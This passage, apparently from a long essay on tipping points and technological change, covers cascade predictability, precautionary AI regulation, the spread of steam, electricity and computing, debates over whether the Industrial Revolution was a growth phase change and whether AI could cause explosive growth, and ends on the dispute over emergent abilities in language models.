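If real cascades work like the simulated ones, no amount of data or ingenuity could overcome such limits. But the exact percentages are uncertain because the simulation left out tightly knit groups and people's limited attention, and the measure used gives a lot of weight to a few very large cascades. Ormerod and Evans (2011), in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes*, got similar results from a different model. They simulated people who make a choice once enough of their contacts have made it, much like Granovetter's rioters. Information available at the start explained an average of 32% to 46% of the variance in cascade size, depending on the type of network.

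### What remains predictable

Averages are much easier to predict than individual cases. Martin and colleagues report that an earlier Twitter model explained 34% of the variance between individual cascades, but its predictions matched average sizes almost perfectly, at 98%. An advertiser who pays for thousands of posts can rely on such a model even though it cannot predict the next hit. This fits the Music Lab experiment, where good songs tended to do better but most had uncertain outcomes.

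Forecasts also improve once a cascade has begun, because early success tends to bring later success. A film's opening weekend predicts its total takings well, but it comes too late to help anyone decide which film to make.

Some trends are steady because they are the sum of many small improvements. Since the 1970s, the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total ever produced has doubled. Planners can use this trend to estimate when solar power will undercut coal in a given country, even if they can't predict how abruptly buyers will respond.

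Observers can often recognise a fragile system without knowing when it will fail. A bank that makes long loans with money that its depositors can withdraw at any time is vulnerable to a run, because each withdrawal gives other depositors a reason to hurry. Deposit insurance weakens this feedback loop without anyone having to forecast a run. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, most of its deposits were above the insured limit. Regulators could have known that in advance, though not the date of the run.

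### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues think that neither engineers nor officials can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause, so a regulator who waits for full evidence may get it too late to act. In their view, governments should be ready to intervene early and at scale, revise rules as evidence arrives, and accept weaker evidence of danger where harm could cascade.

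Their example of early action is closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. They also point out that a flaw in a widely used share-trading program could affect too many firms at once for human inspectors to keep up, so regulators may need automated checks, even though such checks have shortcomings. They would also let regulators tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, without waiting for a study of how likely the harm is.

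Rules that governments can easily revise are also easy to abolish. Kolt and colleagues cite the October 2023 US executive order on AI as an example of adaptable rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Critics of precaution object that it sacrifices the benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit test. Kolt and colleagues reply that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early action grows steadily. If damage doubles every week, a five-week delay makes it 32 times as large, while five weeks of extra safeguards impose only five times the burden of one week. But this assumes that R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is above 1 and that each round of failures happens quickly. If R is 0.9, a fault leads to about ten failures on average before they stop, and waiting for better evidence may be sensible. Regulators would therefore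 have to estimate R, which is the hardest number to measure.

Whether to act on an alarm also depends on the cost of the safeguard. In the housing example, 8 of 107 alarms were correct, or about 7.5%. Acting on every alarm would therefore be worthwhile only if the action cost less than about 7.5% of the damage it would prevent in a real crash. Requiring banks to report more data might meet that condition, but freezing mortgages probably would not.

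Acting early can also cause harm that multiplies. Delaying a useful medical system harms patients for as long as the delay lasts, and the loss grows with time if the system would have helped researchers make further discoveries. Kolt and colleagues claim only that the costs of acting early are "often linear and additive", and leave it to future work to establish where that is true.

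## Did steam, electricity and computing spread through feedback and thresholds?

Reinforcing feedback loops helped steam, electricity and computing spread, and each technology took decades to produce large gains in productivity. The evidence that any of them passed a tipping point is weaker. Many of the thresholds historians have found were prices at which a machine became worth buying, and buyers could switch back if prices changed.

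### Steam: coal, iron and engines

Steam engines first came into wide use in the early 18th century, pumping water out of British coal mines. They burned some of the coal they helped miners reach. Cheap coal later made iron cheaper, and builders used the iron to make more engines. *The Triumvirate* (2021), a history of this loop, reports that the owner of Griff Colliery, near Coventry, spent £900 a year raising water with horses but less than £150 with an engine, not counting the price of the engine.

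The ironworks at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire had a part in every stage. Abraham Darby leased a furnace there in 1708 and fuelled it with coke (coal baked to remove impurities) instead of charcoal. By 1722 the works was casting cylinders for steam engines. In the early 1740s it installed its own engine to pump water back upstream, so the furnace could run all summer, when the stream was unreliable.

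The feedback loop was weak at first. Coalbrookdale had sold only ten cylinders by the end of the 1720s, too few to matter much to the iron trade. Other ironmakers took four decades to follow Darby in smelting with coke. *The Triumvirate* attributes their eventual switch to politics, having found no technical advance that explains it. After Sweden restricted its iron output in 1747, British iron prices rose and investors built new coke furnaces. By the 1790s, British ironmakers smelted only 10% of their iron with charcoal.

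Prices provide the clearest thresholds. Coal smelled foul and its sulphur spoiled many products, so users had to redesign their hearths and furnaces to burn it. Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, dates the take-off of the coal trade to about 1580, when charcoal in London cost twice as much as coal for the same energy and switching to coal became worthwhile.

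Early steam engines used about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, according to *What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*, a review of Allen's work, so they were most practical at coal mines, where fuel was cheapest. The best engines of the late 19th century used less than a pound, which made steam power economical in many more places. This kind of threshold need not involve hysteresis, where adoption persists even after the conditions that led to it are reversed. Some tin mines in Cornwall, which has no coal, ran early engines on coal brought by sea, and seem to have stopped using them when the government raised the tax on that coal.

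Steam spread slowly, though it sped up as engines improved. Builders had put up only about a hundred of Thomas Newcomen's engines by 1733. By one estimate, these engines took an average of 68 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual number in a county, while James Watt's more economical engines, which arrived in 1775, took 18. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) explains that the economy gained little until after 1830 because the industries that used steam were such a small part of it. Between 1850 and 1870, however, steam accounted for two-fifths of the growth in British output per worker, according to Allen's earlier book (2009), which has the same title as his lecture.

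### Electricity: rebuilding the factory

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of a delayed payoff. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), he looked to its history for clues to why computers had not yet raised productivity. American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but in 1899 motors made up less than 5% of their capacity for driving machines. The share reached 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

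The reinforcing loop worked through the price of electricity. Large, busy power stations produce electricity more cheaply than small, underused ones, so new customers helped lower the price, which attracted more customers. Thomas Edison's company encouraged factories to buy motors because they would use power by day, when few people needed electric light.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains why the first electric motors changed so little. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion to rows of machines below. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts.

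From the 1890s, some factories used "group drive", in which a motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so that each department could start and stop on its own. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving reduced total costs by less than 1%.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move them easily, and use the space overhead for cranes. Buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer held up heavy shafts. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so these figures may be somewhat high.

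Even so, companies were slow to rebuild. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that it seldom paid to scrap a steam-era factory that still worked. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Its advantages were greatest in new buildings, in which companies invested heavily during the 1920s.

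Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. The adoption of electricity did not speed up to match, since its share of factory power rose by 20 to 30 percentage points in each of the three decades after 1899. The faster growth must therefore have come from better use of electric motors, or from causes other than electricity.

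There were other causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices after 1920 than a decade earlier. Higher wages encouraged companies to use labour more efficiently. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. David and Wright think that electricity and the new labour market reinforced each other, but the American figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

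Japan's experience fits the argument that old factories held America back. Japan industrialised later and had not finished mechanising its factories when electric motors arrived. Small weaving firms that could not afford steam could go straight from hand looms to electric ones, and by 1930 Japan had gone further than America in electrifying its factories. Britain had caught up with America in factory electrification by the end of the 1930s, yet its manufacturing productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American companies had more experience of adapting to high wages, and that American high schools produced more of the workers that employers wanted for electrified factories.

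Each factory owner had a threshold, the point at which rebuilding for electricity became cheaper than carrying on with steam. But factories wore out at different times, so owners crossed their thresholds one after another and the number of electrified factories rose steadily. Factories did not return to steam, but motors remained the better choice, so this is not evidence of hysteresis. To test for hysteresis, a historian would need to find a place where electricity became much more expensive again and see whether factories there kept their motors.

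### Computing: machines that help to design machines

Intel's engineers laid out the 4004, a 1971 processor with about 2,300 transistors, by hand. Nobody could have designed a chip with a million transistors that way. By the late 1980s, engineers were describing circuits in code, which software helped turn into detailed designs. Each generation of computers thus helped engineers design the next. But chips also improved because companies spent more on research and factories, so we cannot tell from the fall in the price of computing how strong this feedback was.

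Personal computers also benefited from the kind of feedback in Arthur's model of competing technologies. In the 1970s many offices bought machines that did only word processing and ran only the manufacturer's own programs. Personal computers were more flexible, and as they spread, demand for compatible printers grew. Personal computers displaced the specialised machines fairly quickly in the mid-1980s.

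Yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". One reason was that computers were still scarce. According to David and Wright, computers and other office machines provided 1.5% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, about 5% in 1985, 14% in 1990 and 18% in 1992.

Another reason was that companies had not reorganised. Many used personal computers as little more than terminals for the large central computers they already owned. David and Wright compare this to group drive, which added motors to a factory without changing how the factory operated. Measured output also left out some benefits, such as the better service customers get when an airline takes telephone bookings at any hour.

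Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, review evidence that reorganisation was the main obstacle. Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records generally had to wait several years for any savings. Those in areas with few specialists in health computing still had substantially higher costs after six years. Across industries, measured productivity tends to fall in the first years after a company invests in information technology and rise later, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. This is probably because companies spend heavily at first on new processes and other improvements that accountants do not count as assets.

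American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, then slowed about a decade later. Kishtainy notes that computing still took less time to raise productivity than steam had. The comparison with electricity is mixed. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that businesses adopted electricity more broadly than computers, and that the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era.

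### The general mechanism

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg modeled the feedback common to these cases in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies*. In their model, one industry makes a core technology, such as chips, and many others invent applications for it. Better chips make new applications worth inventing. Those applications raise demand for chips, which justifies spending more to improve the chips.

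Suppose a 1% improvement in chips leads software companies to improve their products by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in software leads chip makers to improve chips by 0.5%. (Economists call these ratios elasticities.) Each trip round the loop then produces a further improvement in chips that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the previous one, so the reproduction number R is 0.4. The total improvement in chips is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7%. The feedback adds two-thirds to the first improvement but cannot sustain itself.

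The same links can hold a technology back. If chip makers expect little new software, they will invest little in chips, and software companies will then have little reason to write more. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, note that such models allow both virtuous and vicious circles, and more than one stable outcome. A threshold could then separate these outcomes, and a large early customer might help an industry cross it. The American armed forces, which bought transistors when few others could afford them, may have done this for electronics.

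Even when things go well, companies in the model invest less than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores the benefits to the others. The model in Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* adds a delay, because a new technology raises output only once enough complementary inputs exist. Until then, companies pay to develop these inputs, and output grows slowly or even falls.

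The theory of general-purpose technologies explains why a good technology may disappoint for years, but it doesn't provide a way to recognise one in advance. Scholars have applied the label to many technologies, including lasers, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. David and Wright remark that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. A disappointing start doesn't help identify one either, because technologies that never amount to much also start that way.

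### Hughes: systems with momentum

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes treated electricity supply as a single system of generators, companies, laws, engineers and customers. Such a system grows as its builders fix whichever part is holding back the rest. Early direct current, for instance, could not travel far without heavy losses, so engineers turned to alternating current. As the system grows, more people have money, skills and careers invested in it, and the resulting momentum holds the technology in place once it has spread.

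Hughes's study of the German chemical industry shows how this works. During the First World War, BASF built large high-pressure plants to make ammonia. Afterwards it looked for other ways to use its engineers and equipment for high-pressure chemistry, first to make methanol and then to make petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imported oil, and in 1933 BASF's successor, IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

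Hughes's account implies that people can steer a young system fairly easily, but that a mature one will change course only under strong outside pressure. But momentum has no unit of measurement, so a historian can say that any system that resisted change had a lot of it and any system that gave way had too little. Britain's electricity supply is a hard case. Owners and local authorities had good reason to defend its many small, separate companies, yet Parliament created a Central Electricity Board in 1926, and Britain built most of a national grid between 1929 and 1933.

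Vannuccini and Prytkova think Hughes's approach suits AI better than the theory of general-purpose technologies, because AI depends on chips, data, software and regulation together and is more like infrastructure than a single invention.

### Geels: niches, regimes and outside pressure

Hughes wrote mostly about how systems grow, whereas the Dutch scholar Frank Geels asked how new ones displace old ones. Geels distinguishes three levels. A niche is a protected place where a new technology can survive while it is still worse than the old one for most purposes. The regime is the established way of doing things, including its rules, skills and suppliers. The landscape is the set of conditions that nobody in the industry controls, such as wars and migration.

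Steamships followed this pattern, according to Geels's 2002 study. Early steamships used too much coal to compete with sail on long voyages, but they were useful on rivers and as harbour tugs. From the late 1830s the British government paid steamship companies to carry mail across oceans, because it valued speed and regular timetables. Mass emigration to America then created a market for faster passages. The Suez Canal, opened in 1869, favoured steam because sailing ships had trouble using it. Steam overtook sail in Britain's merchant fleet in the early 1880s, about 70 years after the first commercial steamboats.

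On this account, a transition happens when outside pressure weakens the regime while a niche has a replacement ready, so a better machine alone is not enough. Transitions usually take decades, between 40 and 90 years in case studies. The account would explain why the Swedish restrictions of 1747 mattered so much to British ironmaking. By then, Darby's method had survived for nearly 40 years in a niche, where it was used for cast-iron pots and engine parts.

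Audley Genus and Anne-Marie Coles (2008) object that the length of a transition depends on the start and end dates the historian chooses. The bicycle could be a brief stage between the horse and the car, or a transition of its own. They add that researchers have mostly studied past transitions, which makes it hard to know how often a promising niche and a troubled regime have coincided without a transition following. Boettiger and Hastings found the same problem with warning signals.

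### Perez: boom, crash and golden age

The economist Carlota Perez makes the most specific predictions. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the period since 1771 into five surges, each lasting roughly half a century, based on early factories, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology. In each surge, investors pour money into the new technology until a bubble forms and bursts. The boom leaves behind useful infrastructure, such as railways or fibre-optic cables. If governments then reform finance and institutions, a "golden age" follows, in which the technology spreads widely and benefits more people.

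The railway mania of the 1840s fits Perez's scheme well. British investors lost fortunes when the mania collapsed, but the tracks remained, and the economy prospered in the 1850s and 1860s. Factory electrification fits less well, because Perez's surge of steel and electricity ended around 1918, just before American factories made their largest gains from electric motors. A defender could assign those gains to the next surge, mass production, but then the scheme would fit almost any date for them.

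The dates are flexible in other ways. In earlier work with Christopher Freeman, Perez placed the start of the mass-production era in the 1930s. In her 2002 book she moved it to 1908, the year of Ford's Model T, because there she dates a surge from the technology's arrival rather than from the growth that follows. The gap between crash and golden age also varies, from about two years around 1850 to as many as 14 after 1929. After the 2008 financial crisis, Perez argued that it and the dot-com crash of 2000 were two parts of the same turning point. That may be right, but a reader in 2002 could not have known from the book that a second crash would come before the golden age.

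David and Wright found that computers had spread through American businesses at almost exactly the rate at which small electric motors spread between 1899 and 1914. They declined to use this parallel to forecast a productivity surge like that of the 1920s, because the spread of a technology depends on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made.

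## Was the Industrial Revolution a tipping point in economic growth?

The Industrial Revolution meets two of the three conditions for a tipping point. Reinforcing feedback helped drive it, and the growth it began has lasted for two centuries. The third condition, a threshold, is harder to establish. Some economists think growth had been speeding up for thousands of years, and that the Industrial Revolution was only when this became obvious. The question matters for AI because people who expect AI to make economies grow many times faster often cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent.

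### How abrupt was the change?

In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole gave the classic account of a sharp break in economic growth. According to Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, they found that growth in British output accelerated markedly over about half a century from the late 1700s. Output per head also rose faster than before, even though the population was growing faster than at any other time.

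Newer estimates show growth accelerating more gradually. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) finds no sudden "take-off". According to Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, income per head grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and by 0.48% between 1700 and 1870. Income doubles in about 530 years at the first rate and about 145 at the second. Broadberry thinks Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy seldom shrank. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart, 2026) points out that even in the strongest years total output grew by only 2.3% a year, about the American average since 2000.

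Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* stresses how sudden the change was by the standards of human history. Productivity growth rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. Part of this disagreement is about timescale, since a change that takes two generations seems slow to people living through it even though it looks instantaneous on a chart of 10,000 years.

Income figures may also be a poor guide to when the economy changed. *Accounting for Breakout in Britain* (Tepper and Borowiecki, 2013) estimates how fast the population could grow without making people poorer. That limit rose dramatically during the Industrial Revolution, well before incomes began to grow at modern rates. The economy could therefore have crossed a threshold even though incomes rose slowly.

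### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer argued in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that growth accelerated continuously. In Kremer's model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone else can copy it, so a population ten times as large improves its technology ten times as fast. In a poor farming economy, better technology makes people richer only briefly, because it feeds more children and the population grows. The larger population then has more ideas.

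As evidence, Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which together formed the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

The loop makes the growth rate depend on the size of the population or the economy:

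growth rate = s × size^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. When B is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. In Kremer's simplest version B is 1, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate, and its next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500, the third 250, and so on. After ten doublings the economy is about 1,000 times its original size and will double again within a year. All the doublings together take

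1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2,000 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, so the equation gives an infinite economy by the end of that period. The same thing happens for any B above 0, but it takes longer when B is smaller. When B is 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, and the equation gives an infinite economy after about 3,150 years.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so an equation like this must stop applying before the date when it predicts infinity. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

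David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added chance to the equation. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push growth up or down at every moment, and each shock affects everything that follows. The figure of 0.55 is Roodman's estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BC. Simulations that start at that date take off at widely varying times, so early luck could have made the Industrial Revolution happen much earlier or later.

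The model does not fit the Industrial Revolution perfectly. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance that world output would be as high as it actually was by 1820. That result is only mildly surprising under the model, but Roodman took it as a sign that growth may accelerate in bursts. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, plots doubling time against the size of the world economy, and the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend. The group calls this analysis "very crude".

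### Why the acceleration stopped

Roodman's model, extrapolated from past growth, predicts infinite output this century. But the acceleration stopped in the 20th century, when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. A larger population may still produce more ideas, but higher output no longer leads to more people, which breaks Kremer's feedback loop. Kremer's fuller model allowed for this, with population growth falling once incomes are high enough.

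Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, notes that running water, electricity, cars and computers all arrived without visibly changing that trend. Over the whole of human history, however, the doubling time of world output has fallen from about 100,000 years to a few decades. Extrapolating from the last 150 years suggests that growth will stay steady, while extrapolating from the longer record suggests that it will speed up again. Halperin regards the choice between these two periods as the main question about future growth.

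### A series of growth regimes

The economist Robin Hanson instead interprets history as a series of separate regimes, each with its own steady growth rate, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In one of Hanson's fits, output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial regime is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. The transition to farming therefore sped growth up about 250-fold, and the transition to industry about 140-fold.

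If another transition brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes Hanson's summary of "roughly two weeks or less". Hanson added that even in a "slow" new regime, with a doubling time of two years, the economy would double 20 times in 40 years.

The calculation rests on two past transitions. Cold Takes, a blog that treats explosive growth as a serious possibility, concedes that there is no strong reason to expect a third to resemble them. Hanson's curves also don't explain what starts a new regime. Roodman objects that, taken literally, they imply that the seeds of every economic revolution were present from the beginning, growing too slowly to notice.

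### A single phase change

Many economic historians think the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works. Robert Allen's explanation comes closest to describing a tipping point. He argues that expanding trade made English wages unusually high while coal made energy unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that used coal to save labour. Those machines raised productivity and then wages, which made more labour-saving machines worth inventing.

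This account contains a threshold, the point at which wages are high enough relative to energy prices for inventors to recover their costs. It also has a source of hysteresis, because people do not forget how to build a machine when wages fall.

Other economies may have approached the threshold without crossing it. Before 1800, the richest parts of Europe grew in bursts of a few decades, followed by long stagnation. The leading countries of north-western Europe were not much richer than Italy or China had been at their peaks centuries earlier. Some of these places had high wages without cheap coal, which fits Allen's account. But they differed from Britain in many other ways, so we cannot tell from these cases which missing condition kept them from crossing the threshold.

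The idea that population drove the change does not easily explain where it happened. Britain produced a very large share of the important inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. Kremer's theory could still be right about the world as a whole, since ideas eventually spread. But institutions can matter more than population size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history.

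### Garfinkel's criticism of the data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the evidence for continuous acceleration is very weak. Everyone agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, so the test of continuous acceleration is whether growth had also been rising before then. Most of the premodern figures are guesses. As far as Garfinkel could establish, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC trace back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book.

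The figures do not help much even if they are taken at face value. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean that growth was not accelerating. Archaeologists have also estimated past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and these estimates show a surge in several regions around the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel thinks this evidence fits distinct jumps slightly better than a smooth curve, but sees about a one in three chance that it is worthless for this question.

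Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, showed that the evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the world economy's size in AD 1. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it 13,000 times larger. That is hard to believe, so growth must have been slower earlier. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, that rate would imply about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is believable, and the evidence of acceleration disappears.

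Christiano accepted this point but thought it did little to change which model was more plausible. He argued that a curve with three growth rates needs more adjustable numbers than one that bends continuously, so it should have to fit the data better to be as convincing, and that growth certainly accelerated between 1500 and the 20th century. Garfinkel answered that a phase change lasting a few centuries would look the same, especially because potatoes and maize from the Americas raised populations in Europe and Asia during that period.

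In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, when an economy with any B above 0 also reaches infinity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above 0 was the more important question. Roodman in turn thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that these may all be in the past.

They also disagreed about whether population could explain so much. Garfinkel suggested that in some versions of the theory, eight billion hunter-gatherers would soon innovate much faster than we do, though he admitted this was an unfair stretch. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as "technology", and that a larger population can try out more of those too. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any cause of growth then counts as technology.

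Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the quality of the data, and the others largely concede it. But the records are too poor to either show or rule out continuous acceleration, so they do not establish the phase change.

### Escaping the limit of land

If there was a phase change, a good explanation is that production stopped depending so heavily on land. Before coal, almost all energy came from plants, which people and animals ate and households and workshops burned. The population and the number of tools could grow, but the amount of land could not, so each extra worker added less food than the one before.

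A standard production formula shows how strong this limit was. If a third of income goes to landowners, doubling the number of workers and their equipment raises output by only 59%, so output per worker falls by a fifth. If land earns only a twentieth of income, the same doubling raises output by 93%, and output per worker hardly falls. An economy that moves from the first case to the second can grow much faster without any increase in the rate of invention.

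In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson fitted a model of this kind to centuries of English data. Until 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, as after a plague. Productivity then began to improve. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45%, which under medieval conditions would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but wages stagnated instead. After 1800, they rose more in 60 years than in the previous 200.

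The most telling evidence is that rents stayed almost flat, even though more people and capital were competing for the same fields, which should have let landowners charge much more. Land had evidently become less important, and the timing matches the spread of coal-fired steam power. Other research has found that being near a coalfield helped European cities grow only after 1750. But imported cotton and grain would also have reduced Britain's need for its own land, so flat rents do not show how much of the escape was due to coal.

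Some writers on AI see a parallel with labour. Companies today can build more factories and computers, but not more people. If workers receive 60% of income and the owners of equipment 40%, doubling the equipment raises output by about 32%. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, which would help pay for the next doubling. Such machines could also restore Kremer's loop, because extra output would again lead to more inventors.

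In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make this their main argument that AI could speed up world growth about tenfold. They weigh it against nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can substitute for human labour in general, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

Ending growth's dependence on labour may be harder than ending its dependence on land was. Labour has a far wider range of uses than land, and as countries get richer they spend more on services such as health care, where human work may remain important. Workers' share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Growth would also still depend on the human population if people had to build the chip factories, power stations and data centres that AI needs. Economists could estimate how much labour that supply chain uses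 now without guessing what future AI will be able to do.

### Measuring the acceleration against normal variation

Between 1252 and 1652, British income per head grew by about 0.07% a year. Between 1850 and 1913, it grew by about 1.02% a year, about 15 times as fast. People who expect explosive growth from AI often argue that anyone in 1700 would have dismissed such an acceleration, and that we should not make the same mistake about a tenfold acceleration today.

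Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks the comparison is misleading because growth started so close to zero. Ten times the old average was only 0.7% a year, and early modern Britain often grew that fast in individual years. Ten times the current 2% would be 20%, which countries now very rarely achieve even for one year.

Clancy therefore measured the acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth. Incomes swung widely in early modern Britain, so a 0.95 percentage point increase in average growth was small by comparison. Growth is steadier today, so an increase of the same number of standard deviations would take the richest economies from 2% to about 2.8% a year. Income would then double in about 25 years instead of 35.

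This is a good answer to the claim that a tenfold acceleration could easily happen again because it has happened before, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what a new Industrial Revolution would do. A rich harvest could raise income by several per cent, but the next poor one would reverse the gain. Industrial growth was unprecedented because it lasted. Over the 63 years from 1850 to 1913, annual growth of 1.02% raises income by about 90%, whereas 0.07% raises it by less than 5%. The size of past fluctuations is therefore weak evidence of what happens when an economy escapes one of its limits.

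### What the record implies for AI

The growth record undermines the assumption that growth will stay near 2% just because it has for 150 years. The three readings agree that growth was once much slower for far longer than that, and then sped up. Garfinkel, the main critic of continuous acceleration, still thinks that two past jumps in the growth rate make another more likely than not at some point. Christiano summarizes the historical evidence on whether growth will take off soon as "maybe, maybe not".

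It does not supply a date or a growth rate, and it cannot establish that AI will be the cause, since most inventions, including some very important ones, left the trend unchanged. Roodman's simulations show how unstable such extrapolations are. So many of the simulated futures are extreme that their average output is infinite, and giving them even a tiny weight in a conventional forecast makes its average infinite too. Although an infinite average is useless for planning, it is a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously.

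Forecasts for the next decade or so therefore depend on what AI can do and how quickly companies can use it. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has published scenarios with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. The highest rate would double output in about five years, and the piece compares it to China's growth over the 25 years it took to go from poverty to advanced technology. But China could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed, while the leading economies would have to develop their own. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep increasing explosively, yet consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, well above Clancy's 2.8%.

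The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators of an economic transformation, and in July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of one. But national figures can be late to show such a change. To adapt an example from Christiano, suppose an automated sector grows by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. When that sector makes up 1% of the economy, it adds half a percentage point to growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. About six years later, it makes up 10% and adds five points.

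## Do steady gains in AI ability have sudden effects?

Steady gains in AI ability can have sudden effects even without feedback or a tipping point. A model that improves slightly every month may fail at nearly all tasks of a certain kind for years, then succeed at most of them within a few months. Researchers first argued about such jumps in the test scores of language models. Recent records from software, mathematics and forecasting show larger jumps.

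### The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers train language models to predict the next word of a text. As they use more data and computing power, the models' average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. But Kolt and colleagues point out that the curve does not show which tasks a model will be able to do.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. An ability can meet this definition whatever caused it to appear, so the label alone is not evidence of a tipping point.

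Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has several steps, a model is equally likely to get each one right, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The model's chance of completing the task is then its accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task | Success on a hundred-step task |
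|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

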